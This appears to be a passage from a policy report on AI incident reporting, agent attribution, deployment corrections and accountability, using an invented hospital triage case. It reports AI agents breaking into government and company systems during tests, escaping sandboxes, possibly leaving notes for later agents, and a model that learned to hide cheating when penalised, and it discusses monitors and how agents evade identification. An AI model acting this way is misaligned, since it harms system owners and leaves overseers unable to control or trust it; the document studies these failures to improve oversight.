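| Model developer | The request, the answer, the model version and the server | Who the patient was, whether the nurse followed the rating, and the outcome |

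The developer has the technical evidence but no reason to look at it unless someone reports a problem.

The man may complain about the wait without knowing about the assistant, and the hospital may treat his complaint as a staffing matter. If the hospital does tell the vendor, the vendor may restore the old instructions, close the ticket and tell nobody else. Suppose news of a failure has a 70% chance of being passed on at each of three steps: from the ward to the hospital's managers, from the managers to the vendor, and from the vendor to the developer. The developer would then hear about only 34% or so of failures (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

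The same failure can also enter the records several times. The hospital might report a delayed diagnosis to a health regulator, the vendor might report a software fault to an AI regulator, and a journalist might submit the story to a public database. An analyst who combined these sources would count three incidents unless something linked them. The identification number that Sidhu and colleagues propose would link reports from different organisations only if they all knew it. It would also be useful to include the identification number of the original request to the model, because the vendor and the developer both have it and could match their records without exchanging the patient's name.

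### Who has to report

Of the existing laws, the EU AI Act assigns reporting duties most closely along the supply chain. It places duties on the vendor, on developers of the most powerful models and, under Article 26, on the hospital as deployer. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's developer (here, the vendor), then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The EU has postponed the deployer's duty along with the other core rules for high-risk systems.

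Telling the vendor first should get the fault fixed sooner. It also gives the vendor time to prepare its own account, but the authorities can compare that account with the hospital's. The Act does not appear to require the vendor to tell the model's developer, so whether it does so depends on their contract.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require only frontier developers to report incidents, although these companies see the least of what happens to patients. California partly compensates by also accepting reports of critical safety incidents from the public. One man's heart attack would almost certainly not be a reportable incident in any of the three states.

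CSET proposes three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report other incidents to an agency or a professional body. A citizen channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. CSET calls the framework "federated", meaning one central authority would set minimum requirements and other agencies would adapt them to their own fields.

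| Party | EU AI Act | Three US state laws | CSET's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or nurse | May complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act | No duty; may report to the state in California | Citizen or voluntary channel |
| Hospital | Must tell the vendor, then the authorities (postponed) | No duty | Mandatory if regulations cover the incident, otherwise voluntary |
| Vendor | Must tell the national authorities (probably not binding yet) | No duty, unless it is a frontier developer | Same as the hospital |
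| Model developer | Must tell the AI Office, if its model is among the most powerful | Must tell the state, if it is a frontier developer | Same as the hospital |

Of these proposals, only CSET's includes everyone in the chest pain case. But it would impose the mandatory duty on "relevant AI actors", so regulators would still have to decide whether the hospital, the vendor or both must file. It seems best to require each organisation to report what it can see directly. The hospital would report the outcome, and the vendor the configuration. The vendor would also have to notify the model's developer, who would then supply the model version and server records. This would produce several reports on each incident, which is harmless if they share an incident number.

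### What developers say they do

A developer could also trace harm in its customers' products without waiting for a law. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Eight explicitly offered bug bounties, which reward people for reporting weaknesses, but only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered "downstream attribution", or tracing a problem to a particular use of their technology.

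NVIDIA says its models embed watermarks in their output so that others can tell where it came from. Microsoft offers its customers a tool for monitoring AI applications and agents in use. Neither measure would be likely to reveal the chest pain failure. A watermark needs a fairly long text, and the model's output, "low urgency", was only two words. The monitoring tool would show a normal answer unless someone also entered what happened to the patient.

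Sidhu and colleagues caution that the survey doesn't capture all of companies' internal practices. A company may trace harm without publicizing it, or its contracts may require vendors to report incidents. The survey can also understate what a company has made public. For example, it gives Magic, a small AI developer, no credit for reporting channels, although the accompanying description mentions a web form for reporting suspected security weaknesses. A published commitment doesn't show how many reports arrived, how quickly anyone read them, or whether a vendor ever got an answer, so a regulator would need to ask for that information.

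### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can report a weakness before it hurts anyone. In cybersecurity, they usually tell the software's maker first, allow time for a repair, and then publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending this practice beyond security vulnerabilities to any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended scope. For example, a researcher might find that an AI triage assistant rates women as less urgent than men with identical symptoms. A programme that accepts only security vulnerabilities could reject this report because no hacker is involved.

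In 2025, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the form and the routing system. Before building it, the team compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the researchers the team spoke to did not know that some of these systems existed.

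Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the product or service through which the person used it, and the location, since laws differ. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. But researchers want short forms. To meet both needs, FLARE-AI starts with a few classifying questions and then shows only the relevant fields. It has 17 to 30 fields, depending on the answers, and only six are mandatory.

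The reporter can then send one report to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases, or download it and send it privately. Some flaws affect many companies' models at once, and a researcher who finds one currently has to work out who is affected and fill in a different form for each. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes another method, in which organisations subscribe to the labels on reports. Meta could receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, for instance, and a government agency could receive those tagged as a cybersecurity risk. If the triage vendor subscribed to the label for its underlying model, it would hear about flaws that researchers had found in other products.

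Companies can share a reporting form more easily than legal protection. A company can promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules, but the promise doesn't bind other companies, so someone testing a flaw in five companies' models would need a promise from each. Companies also can't waive criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves such images from an image generator as evidence may be breaking the law. Only one of the 12 systems offered guidance on this.

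Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some researchers tried the form on flaws they had already found. This is good evidence that the form suits the people who would use it, but not that it gets flaws repaired faster. If reports are routed widely, each extra recipient could leak instructions for exploiting a flaw before the developers have fixed it, so a coordinator would have to check who subscribes to which labels.

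### OpenAI's notice to Australia

Unlike a researcher who reports a flaw, the owner of a website that an agent breaks into has not chosen to study the system and may not know that the agent was there. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

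*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own, but did not access individual patients' records. The government also said no personal information had been accessed, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

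The agency didn't notice the break-in. Documents tabled in parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that news of it then spread slowly.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The model breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
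| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called how it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that it also admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said that in hindsight they should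 have gone directly to government officials, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

OpenAI's choice of inbox makes some sense, because outside researchers would report a weakness there, but OpenAI's own model had already exploited this one. Checking the inbox once a day may be adequate for a researcher's tip, but it is too slow for a break-in. The government also bears some responsibility, since its agency had the email for more than a week before the prime minister's office heard about it.

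In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later public statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no urgent need to change its passwords. This is a reason to update early notices rather than delay them, since a month of investigation before the email evidently hadn't prevented the error.

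OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian government sites, where it was less clear that the models had done anything wrong. At a Victorian health agency, for example, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said that whether this information should have been accessible depended on the agency's policies. A company that finds such activity should therefore notify the site's owner even when it doubts that a breach occurred, because only the owner can determine whether one did.

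The organisation that ran the agent should have the duty to notify the owner of the system the agent entered, since it may be the only one that knows. It could send a short notice as soon as it has good evidence of the intrusion, without waiting to learn why it happened. The notice should give the time, the method of entry, what the agent may have taken or changed, and a contact available at all hours. It should go to the owner's emergency contact and to the national cybersecurity agency, in case one of them misses it. Some notices will be false alarms, but checking a server unnecessarily usually does much less harm than leaving an intrusion unexamined for a month.

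In the chest pain case, only the hospital knows who the affected patient is. If the vendor found that its shortened instructions had lowered ratings between March 11 and 17, it should send each hospital a list of the doubtful ratings. The hospitals could then contact the patients, some of whom might still need treatment.

### Identifying agents

Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI found it and wrote to the agency. In July, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees the network traffic, while the company hosting the model has logs linked to a customer's account, and neither can connect the two alone. The Hugging Face attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two companies' separate investigations were connected. GovAI now recommends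 that regulators require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions.

Chocron and colleagues propose a method for tracing an AI agent to the account behind it. An authorised body, such as the police, puts a distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example by including a made-up reference number in a support message. The agent passes the text to its model. The authorised body then asks the hosting company to search its logs for the text over a short period, which leads to the session and the account. The method worked almost perfectly in tests with operators who weren't trying to hide.

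A criminal could install software that rewrites incoming text and removes such codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore use clues in the meaning of the content, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, which the agent needs to do its task. These clues are less distinctive than codes, so several are needed. Suppose one session in 1,000 matches any given clue by chance, the clues are independent, and the company hosted ten million sessions in the period. One clue would match about 10,000 innocent sessions, two about ten, and three probably none.

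This method requires someone to notice the agent while it is still active, so it wouldn't have helped Services Australia. It also relies on an honest hosting company that keeps adequate logs.

Another approach is to give every agent an identifier in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals for verifiable digital identities, identifiers that distinguish separate conversations with the same model, and records of what a user has allowed an agent to do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also proposes linking each agent to a named human accountable for it. For an agent that books hospital appointments, the record might contain the agent's identifier, the session, the model version, the hospital, the responsible employee, the agent's permissions and an address for complaints.

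Identifying the session matters because agents are easy to copy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether identical copies of a model are one agent or many, and argues that the law can't assign responsibility without establishing which AI did what. If 500 copies of the booking agent are running and one leaks a patient's file, a shared identifier would point to the hospital but not the session that leaked the file.

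Identifiers could threaten privacy. If an agent showed every website the same number, the websites could combine their records and learn that its user had looked up a cancer clinic, a divorce lawyer and a new job. It would be better for the agent to show a new number each session, one that the website couldn't trace to the owner. As with a car's number plate, the issuer would reveal the owner only in response to an authorised request. The issuer would then hold very sensitive records, so someone would have to audit the requests.

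Evasion is a bigger problem. A criminal can remove an identifier or copy someone else's, and an agent's stated name doesn't prove its identity. A genuine identifier can also get lost. Gibson reports that OpenAI's agents collected data from one Australian institute through other companies' browsing and download services. The institute may therefore have seen only those services. An operator could attach the identifier at a network gateway that the agent can't alter, but if the agent escaped by another route, its traffic wouldn't carry the identifier.

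The *International AI Safety Report* says it is too early to tell whether these systems will work at scale. They seem most useful for agents whose operators have nothing to hide but haven't noticed a problem, which describes the Australian case quite well. If the portal had recorded an OpenAI identifier and its staff had checked the logs, they could have contacted the company in June.

### Open-weight models

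These methods mostly assume that some company hosts the model and keeps logs. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their method. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

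In a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab about New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should span the whole supply chain because open weights prevent developers from observing incidents. They also object to using the computing power used to train a model as the test for who is covered. A small model can do serious damage if it runs an agent with access to a bank account, so they would consider the model's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They say the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

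The argument for extending reporting duties along the supply chain is convincing, but a duty on everyone who downloads a model would be impossible to enforce. A regulator could instead require reports from organisations that sell products built on open-weight models or use them in high-risk settings, and let everyone else report voluntarily. Reports of a worm would still have to come from its victims, because its author would not report it.

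If the triage assistant used an open-weight model on the vendor's own servers, the investigation might even be easier. The vendor would have the weights, the configuration and the logs, and could replay the nurse's note without anyone's permission. But other companies using the same model would learn nothing unless the vendor told them. The vendor could send its report to the model's developer and to a coordinating body that labels reports by model. The developer might then release a corrected version, but it couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

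## Correcting the failure and sharing the lesson

A corrected model protects patients only in hospitals that have installed it. Until then, the hospital in the chest pain case can contain the failure by switching the assistant off and letting nurses set urgency levels. It can restore service once the vendor puts the old instructions back, but this is only a partial correction, because the record lookup can still fail without anyone noticing. The vendor also has to fix the lookup, test the repair, and tell other hospitals what happened. A short first warning should go out long before the repair is finished, since other hospitals may be running the same faulty instructions that night.

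### Choosing a correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a developer can do about a dangerous model already in use. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. All five measures restrict access to the model, while repairing it comes in the last of the paper's four stages, after preparation, monitoring and execution.

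In one invented case, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour. AI agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run continuously, and journalists discover that somebody is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit, except for pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It also contacts other safety-critical customers about switching to fallback systems. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions, it lifts the limit.

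Exempting the emergency services makes sense when the problem is misuse, because they did nothing wrong and need the model. It would be a mistake if the model itself were faulty, because errors in the exempt customers' work injure people. In either case, a hospital needs a fallback, even if it is only a paper form and enough nurses who remember how to use it.

The table compares the main corrections, including repairs. Speeds without a named case are rough estimates.

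| Correction | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users or request rates | Minutes to hours; Anthropic cut off its contractors' improper access in 90 minutes | Only the accounts or volumes chosen | Honest users lose service, and a banned user may open a new account |
| Switching off a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Every task that uses it | The system may do worse without it |
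| Changing instructions or filters | Hours | Every request through that product | Other answers may change, and filters block some harmless ones |
| Rolling back to an old version | About a day for GPT-4o in 2025 | Everyone on the hosted service | Old faults return, and an agent's harmful memories may remain |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Products that adopt the new version | Unrelated behaviour may change |
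| Withdrawal | Hours to switch off; much longer to replace | Everyone, if no copies exist elsewhere | Dependent services stop, and investigators may be unable to replay the failure |

A company will usually need a fast correction to contain the failure and a slower one to remove the cause, but the fast one can make the failure worse. Suppose the vendor noticed that the record lookup had timed out that night and switched it off as a precaution, leaving the shortened instructions in place. The vendor would then be permanently running the combination that produced the most bad ratings in the invented replay results, 12% compared with 2% when the lookup worked.

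AWS advises its customers to draw up a containment decision tree before any incident, showing what they can isolate without breaking the rest of the service and the consequences of doing nothing. It also recommends listing each AI system's accounts, keys and access tokens. This list is especially important for agents, because stopping an agent's program doesn't cancel a password it has already copied.

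Companies also have reasons to delay. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer who pulls a model early could damage its reputation, lose revenue, face legal trouble and fall behind less careful competitors. They want developers to set triggers for action in advance and to include the right to restrict access in customers' contracts. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also recommends setting thresholds in advance, along with continuous logging. For the triage assistant, the trigger might be any confirmed heart attack that it had rated low urgency. If the vendor and hospital had agreed on this beforehand, they would not have to argue during an incident about whether one case was enough to act.

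### Conditions for resuming

O'Brien and colleagues were writing about models that customers were already using. The breakouts of 2026 happened largely in tests, and NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October guidance mainly for training and testing. The agencies recommend a policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, software that enforces the policy automatically, and drills. Automatic enforcement is the most important addition, because an agent can do a lot of damage while an employee is reading the alert. Anthropic does this with a classifier that ends a test when an agent tries to escape.

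One of the agencies' ten practices covers recovery. According to its title, operators should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. Hoefer writes that the agencies also call for a root cause analysis and an after-action report. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that they want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, and only after hearing the risks. Executives have enough authority to make these decisions, but they also have a strong commercial reason to restart, so their involvement works best alongside the outside auditors the agencies recommend.

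A restart can also fail because of what earlier agents left behind. The agencies want testers to look for ways an agent could persist in a system or communicate without permission, and Johnson points out that agents could use these to leave notes for one another. Restoring a clean copy of the model would achieve little if the new agent could read the old agent's notes on how to get out.

Anthropic's response last summer shows how containment can be too narrow. On July 23 it stopped its models' hacking tests, where the intrusions had occurred. In August, a model in a different kind of test submitted more visa applications on the live State Department site, as one had in May. Both kinds of test had live internet access, which Anthropic removed from all its internal tests only in the autumn. Anthropic may not have known about the May applications when it chose what to stop. Still, anyone deciding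 what to pause should identify the condition that made the failure possible and check which other systems share it.

A cautious restart of the triage assistant might begin at one hospital, with a senior nurse checking every rating for a week. At 200 patients a day, the nurse would check 1,400 ratings. This would expose a common fault but probably provide very little evidence about a rare one.

The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost that in their tests, because people can't read so much data. This makes containment harder to verify, since the monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it watches.

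### Testing the repair

Engineers can read a fix to ordinary code and work out much of what it affects, but nobody can do this with a change to a model's weights. Even a new sentence in the model's instructions can have effects its author didn't expect. A repair to a learned system therefore needs separate evidence of its effects.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues tested a fix on the coding agent whose memories had made it refuse fewer harmful requests. The agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and telling it to treat the memories only as references recovered 12.5 of those points, or 28%. A company could accurately report that such a fix had improved safety, even though the agent still did not refuse a third of the harmful requests.

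Fixing one failure can also cause or expose another. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 to ignore commands hidden in web pages, and this training probably explains why the model replaced some search results with invented ones. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying bug, but removing it exposed a worse one. The most worrying case is the research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide the cheating. People would check that repair by reading what the model writes, so the failure seems to disappear.

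Suppose the vendor responds to the heart attack by adding a line to the instructions: "Always treat chest pain as urgent." Replaying the nurse's note would make this look like a complete success. A wider set of tests might give these invented results:

| Test cases | Wrong ratings before | Wrong ratings after |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's original note | 12% | 0% |
| Other notes that mention chest pain | 9% | 1% |
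| Heart attacks with jaw pain or nausea but no chest pain | 14% | 14% |
| Minor muscle strains in the chest, wrongly rated urgent | 5% | 60% |

The new line fixes the reported case but doesn't help patients whose heart attacks look different. It also fills the urgent queue with people who have pulled muscles, so people with strokes may wait longer. A hurried vendor would leave out the third and fourth rows.

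Thousands of clean tests can miss a failure if they cover too few different cases. By the arithmetic for replays, about 3,000 independent runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only for cases like the ones tested. Suppose the assistant always fails on 1% of the ways nurses describe a heart attack and never on the rest. If the vendor tests 30 randomly chosen descriptions 100 times each, there is a 74% chance (0.99 to the power of 30) that all 3,000 runs will be clean and the vendor will miss the problem. Testing 3,000 different descriptions once each would almost certainly find it.

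A vendor that tries one repair after another runs a different risk, that a useless repair will pass testing by luck. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs and the vendor tests each attempted repair with 1,000 runs. A repair that does nothing has a 37% chance of passing. If the vendor tries five useless repairs, the chance that at least one passes and gets released is about 90%. With little extra work, the vendor can test the chosen repair again on cases that weren't used to choose it, and record how many earlier attempts failed.

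Testing cannot show that a rare failure has been eliminated, but it can put an upper limit on the failure rate for a stated model version, configuration and range of cases. The correction report should give that limit and its conditions instead of the word "fixed". Readers can then multiply the limit by the number of patients to see how many bad ratings it still allows.

### Versions that stay in use

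A carmaker can recall a faulty brake because each car has a serial number and usually a registered owner. Gailmard and colleagues point out that two US regulators, the FDA and NHTSA, can use their existing recall authority over products that contain AI. If the triage assistant is a medical device, the FDA could act against the vendor's product.

A model can't be retrieved once its developer has published the weights. Anyone may have copied the file, renamed it, or trained it further into a new model that keeps the flaw. The copies work offline and send no data back to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them. The developer can publish a warning and a better version, and the large websites that host such files can remove the old one, but this mostly helps people who want the correction. A developer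 that releases weights therefore gives up some of its ability to correct the model later, so the most thorough testing should happen before release.

Hosted models are easier to correct, though less so than they appear. Many developers let customers stay on a dated version so that their products don't change unexpectedly. The triage vendor has good reason to do this, because it tested its instructions on one particular version. But if that version is faulty, the vendor will still be using it after the developer releases a repaired one. If a fifth of the customers still on the old version moved each month, 7% would remain on it after a year.

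The developer could end this by switching the old version off, but a forced move to an untested version might cause new errors in a hospital. A reasonable compromise is to set a firm retirement date, tell every customer on the old version what the fault is, and choose an earlier date if the fault is dangerous. Other companies may also host the model. Anthropic's routing error, for example, was not yet fully fixed on Amazon's platform when Anthropic published its account. O'Brien and colleagues advise particular care where partners hold the weights, since a developer can't switch off a model running on someone else's servers.

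### Passing the lesson on

The people who could use the lesson from the chest pain case need different things. Other hospitals need to know which release is affected and what to do immediately. Other vendors need to know that the model underrates chest pain when a lookup fails and the instructions lack detail. Rival developers would want the test that exposed the weakness so they can run it on their own models.

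Only the last group has a dedicated channel, and it is narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the industry body's members signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have been piloting it. They share information about exploitable flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as people trying to steal models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests, safeguards and monitoring.

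These limits answer some real objections. Rivals who discuss their products in private risk breaking competition law, and companies don't want to reveal trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to deal with both problems. It also argues that a narrow scope brings together the engineers who work on a given problem and spares them irrelevant messages. But the chest pain fault would probably fall outside the agreement, which targets the most serious risks peculiar to frontier AI, and the vendor and the hospitals aren't members. The Forum plans to admit more frontier companies and explore sharing with governments, but neither step would include the vendor or the hospitals.

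In its May 2026 brief, the Forum also recommends that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would share less if it did. That is sensible as long as sharing doesn't cancel a reporting duty that already exists. A company should not be able to tell five competitors about a serious incident and skip a required report to the government. The Forum's members would have to file most of the reports, so its preference for narrow mandates is also in their interest.

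Public vulnerability catalogues reach far more people. A CVE entry works best when one product has a flaw, its maker repairs it, and users can check whether they have the repaired version. EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, had roughly this shape. The triage fault doesn't. It appears in some fraction of runs, depends on the vendor's instructions as well as the model, and may have no version in which the rate is zero. A useful entry for it would need extra fields:

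| Field | Ordinary software flaw | Triage fault (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | Product and version | Model version, with short instructions and a failed lookup |
| Reproduction | Steps that trigger it | Test notes, number of runs and failure rate |
| Status | Fixed in version 5.4 | Reduced from 12% to 1%; ceiling on other wordings unknown |
| Interim advice | Switch off the feature | Rate by hand whenever the lookup fails |

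The shared identifier would still be valuable, because it would let a hospital, a vendor and a developer tell that they were discussing the same fault. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended including AI in vulnerability response and setting up an information-sharing centre for AI security threats. Both proposals are about security, so there might again be no place to report a fault that doesn't involve an attacker.

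Security is also the best argument against sharing too widely. Details of how to bypass a model's safeguards help attackers as well as defenders. With ordinary software, people usually wait for a repair before publishing such details. When a model's weights have been published, the repair may never reach the copies, so waiting for it could delay publication indefinitely. It seems better to publish the affected versions and interim advice at once, and to set a fixed date for publishing the method of attack. Until that date, the method would be shared only with people who can build defences. There is hardly any reason to delay publishing the triage fault, since nobody gains by exploiting it.

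GovAI would go further than sharing. It recommends requiring developers to make plans to fix failures, following up to make sure they carry them out, and spreading the lessons across the industry. It notes that EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely. For the chest pain case, a plan that someone could check might look like this:

| Action | Responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|
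| Restore the full instructions | Vendor | The fingerprint matches at every hospital |
| Warn staff when the lookup fails | Vendor | A simulated timeout produces the warning |
| Replace the old chest pain guideline | Hospital | The log shows the current edition |
| Test the weakness in other medical products | Model developer | Results sent to each vendor concerned |

Most of these checks take minutes, which matters because regulators have few staff. Gailmard and colleagues give the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute as $10 million, when Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone. A regulator that size couldn't retest every repair, but it could check a random sample of plans and concentrate on companies that failed. The Forum also warns that requiring reports doesn't create the capacity to act on them. Checking that the vendor carried out its plan is easier than checking that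 the plan worked, so the sample should include some new tests of the assistant.

### Whether reporting prevents repeats

The Forum says its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but its brief gives no figures or examples. Johnson lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations in 2026. All four belong to the agreement (Google through Google DeepMind), which covers dangerous hacking and autonomy, yet they had much the same kind of failure more than a year after they agreed to share.

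This doesn't prove that sharing failed. Anthropic took months to find its own earliest cases and couldn't have shared them before then. Nobody knows how many escapes the agreement prevented, or how many happened. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers described hundreds or even thousands of possible escapes over the summer.

The best evidence from AI is that Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and began searching its own transcripts within two days of OpenAI admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find and halt the same kind of failure. That disclosure was a public announcement, though, and the August visa applications show that the lesson still had not spread widely within one company.

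Even in sectors with a longer history of incident reporting, there is fairly good evidence that reports lead to corrections but surprisingly little that those corrections prevent repeat failures. NASA can identify hazards that were corrected after a pilot's report, but not how many crashes were avoided as a result. Wei and Heim cite one measured benefit, a fall in identity theft complaints where state laws required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. That fall may have come from companies taking more care to avoid an embarrassing notice, rather than from learning from one another's mistakes. In rail, some companies left the close-call reporting system because they thought it was ineffective.

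AI could produce better evidence than aviation has, because people can test an AI system for a known fault without waiting for an accident. Suppose a coordinating body sent a warning about the triage fault to about 190 hospitals at once, and gave a randomly chosen half of them a set of test notes to run on their own assistant. After 30 days, the vendor could test every hospital's assistant with new notes. If 50% of the hospitals that received only the warning had removed the fault, compared with 70% of those that also received test notes, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would measure repairs rather than heart attacks avoided, but it would show which kind of warning leads more hospitals to fix the fault.

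## How reports support accountability

Fixing the fault in every other hospital's assistant would not help the man who waited four hours with chest pain. He may want to know who was responsible, hear an explanation and receive compensation. An incident report could help him with all three, but a company may be less willing to write a candid report if he can use it in court.

### The steps of accountability

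Holding someone accountable takes several steps, and each relies on a different record or duty. Someone has to identify a responsible party, who then has to explain what happened. A judge (a court, a regulator or anyone else with authority over that party) needs enough information to assess the explanation, and a consequence has to follow. The table uses a hypothetical case in which the patient-record lookup failed because the hospital's record system was overloaded.

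| Step | Record or duty behind it | In the chest pain case | How an uncertain cause can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Records of versions and changes | The vendor shortened the instructions; the hospital ran the record system | Each blames the other's fault |
| Explanation | The duty to file initial and final reports | The vendor explains why it thought the change minor | "Unknown" may be honest or merely convenient |
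| Informed judge | Preserved logs, replays, access for investigators | A regulator compares the vendor's account with the hospital's | Only the model's developer can run the decisive test |
| Consequence | Fines, compensation, restrictions | The man receives damages | A court may require proof that a particular fault caused the harm |

The first step is hard when two faults interact. In the invented replay results, either fault alone raised the share of bad ratings from 1% to 2%, but both together raised it to 12%. The vendor and the hospital can each correctly say that its own fault would have done little harm without the other's.

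One way to divide the responsibility is to average each fault's effect over the two possible orders of adding them. The shortened instructions add one point if they come first and ten if they come second, an average of 5.5. The failed lookup has the same average, so each fault accounts for half of the 11 extra points. A court might still hold the vendor more responsible, because it should have expected lookups to fail sometimes.

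When an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, there may be nobody to blame under criminal law. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In such a case, perhaps no person had that intention. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack others. That conclusion is probably too broad, since a victim who sues for negligence has to show a lack of reasonable care, not intent.

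A regulator can enforce some duties without knowing what caused the harm. For example, it can check whether a vendor kept its logs for the required period and whether the vendor mentioned the shortened instructions in its report.

### Who responds to AI incidents

Incidents often draw no response even when a responsible party is identified. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 associated reports. They sorted the incidents by the kind of people harmed and by whether the developer and deployer were known. They then read 638 reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a response. Finally, they grouped similar incidents, such as Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, to see which kinds drew a response.

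The editors meant "response" to cover only official public statements from the organisation allegedly responsible. Only five of the 163 reports they tagged met that definition. (One passage of the study gives the total as 64, but 163 fits its other figures.) The rest were mainly remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, or reactions from victims, lawmakers and other people who bore no responsibility. In the official statements, the organisations promised to learn from the incidents but didn't explain what they had learned or would change.

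| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, as both developer and deployer | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues conclude that a response is no more likely, and may be less likely, when the responsible party is known. The table is weak evidence that a response is less likely. When nobody knows who was responsible, any tagged response must be a reaction from someone else, so the 29% measures public outcry. And with only 48 incidents, a gap as large as the one between 45% and 33% would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

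The first claim is better supported. The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents, or about 690 cases, yet the editors tagged only five official statements. They began tagging in 2023 and surely missed some, and news reports are a biased sample of incidents. But official explanations could be common only if the editors had missed a great many of them.

Legal duties and powerful victims seem to matter more for accountability than knowing which company was responsible. In seven incidents that drew a response, a company's own product had harmed its users. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, partly under existing trade and data laws. Most of the other companies did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an investigation within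 a month when one of its products harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and the Microsoft comparison rests on only two cases.

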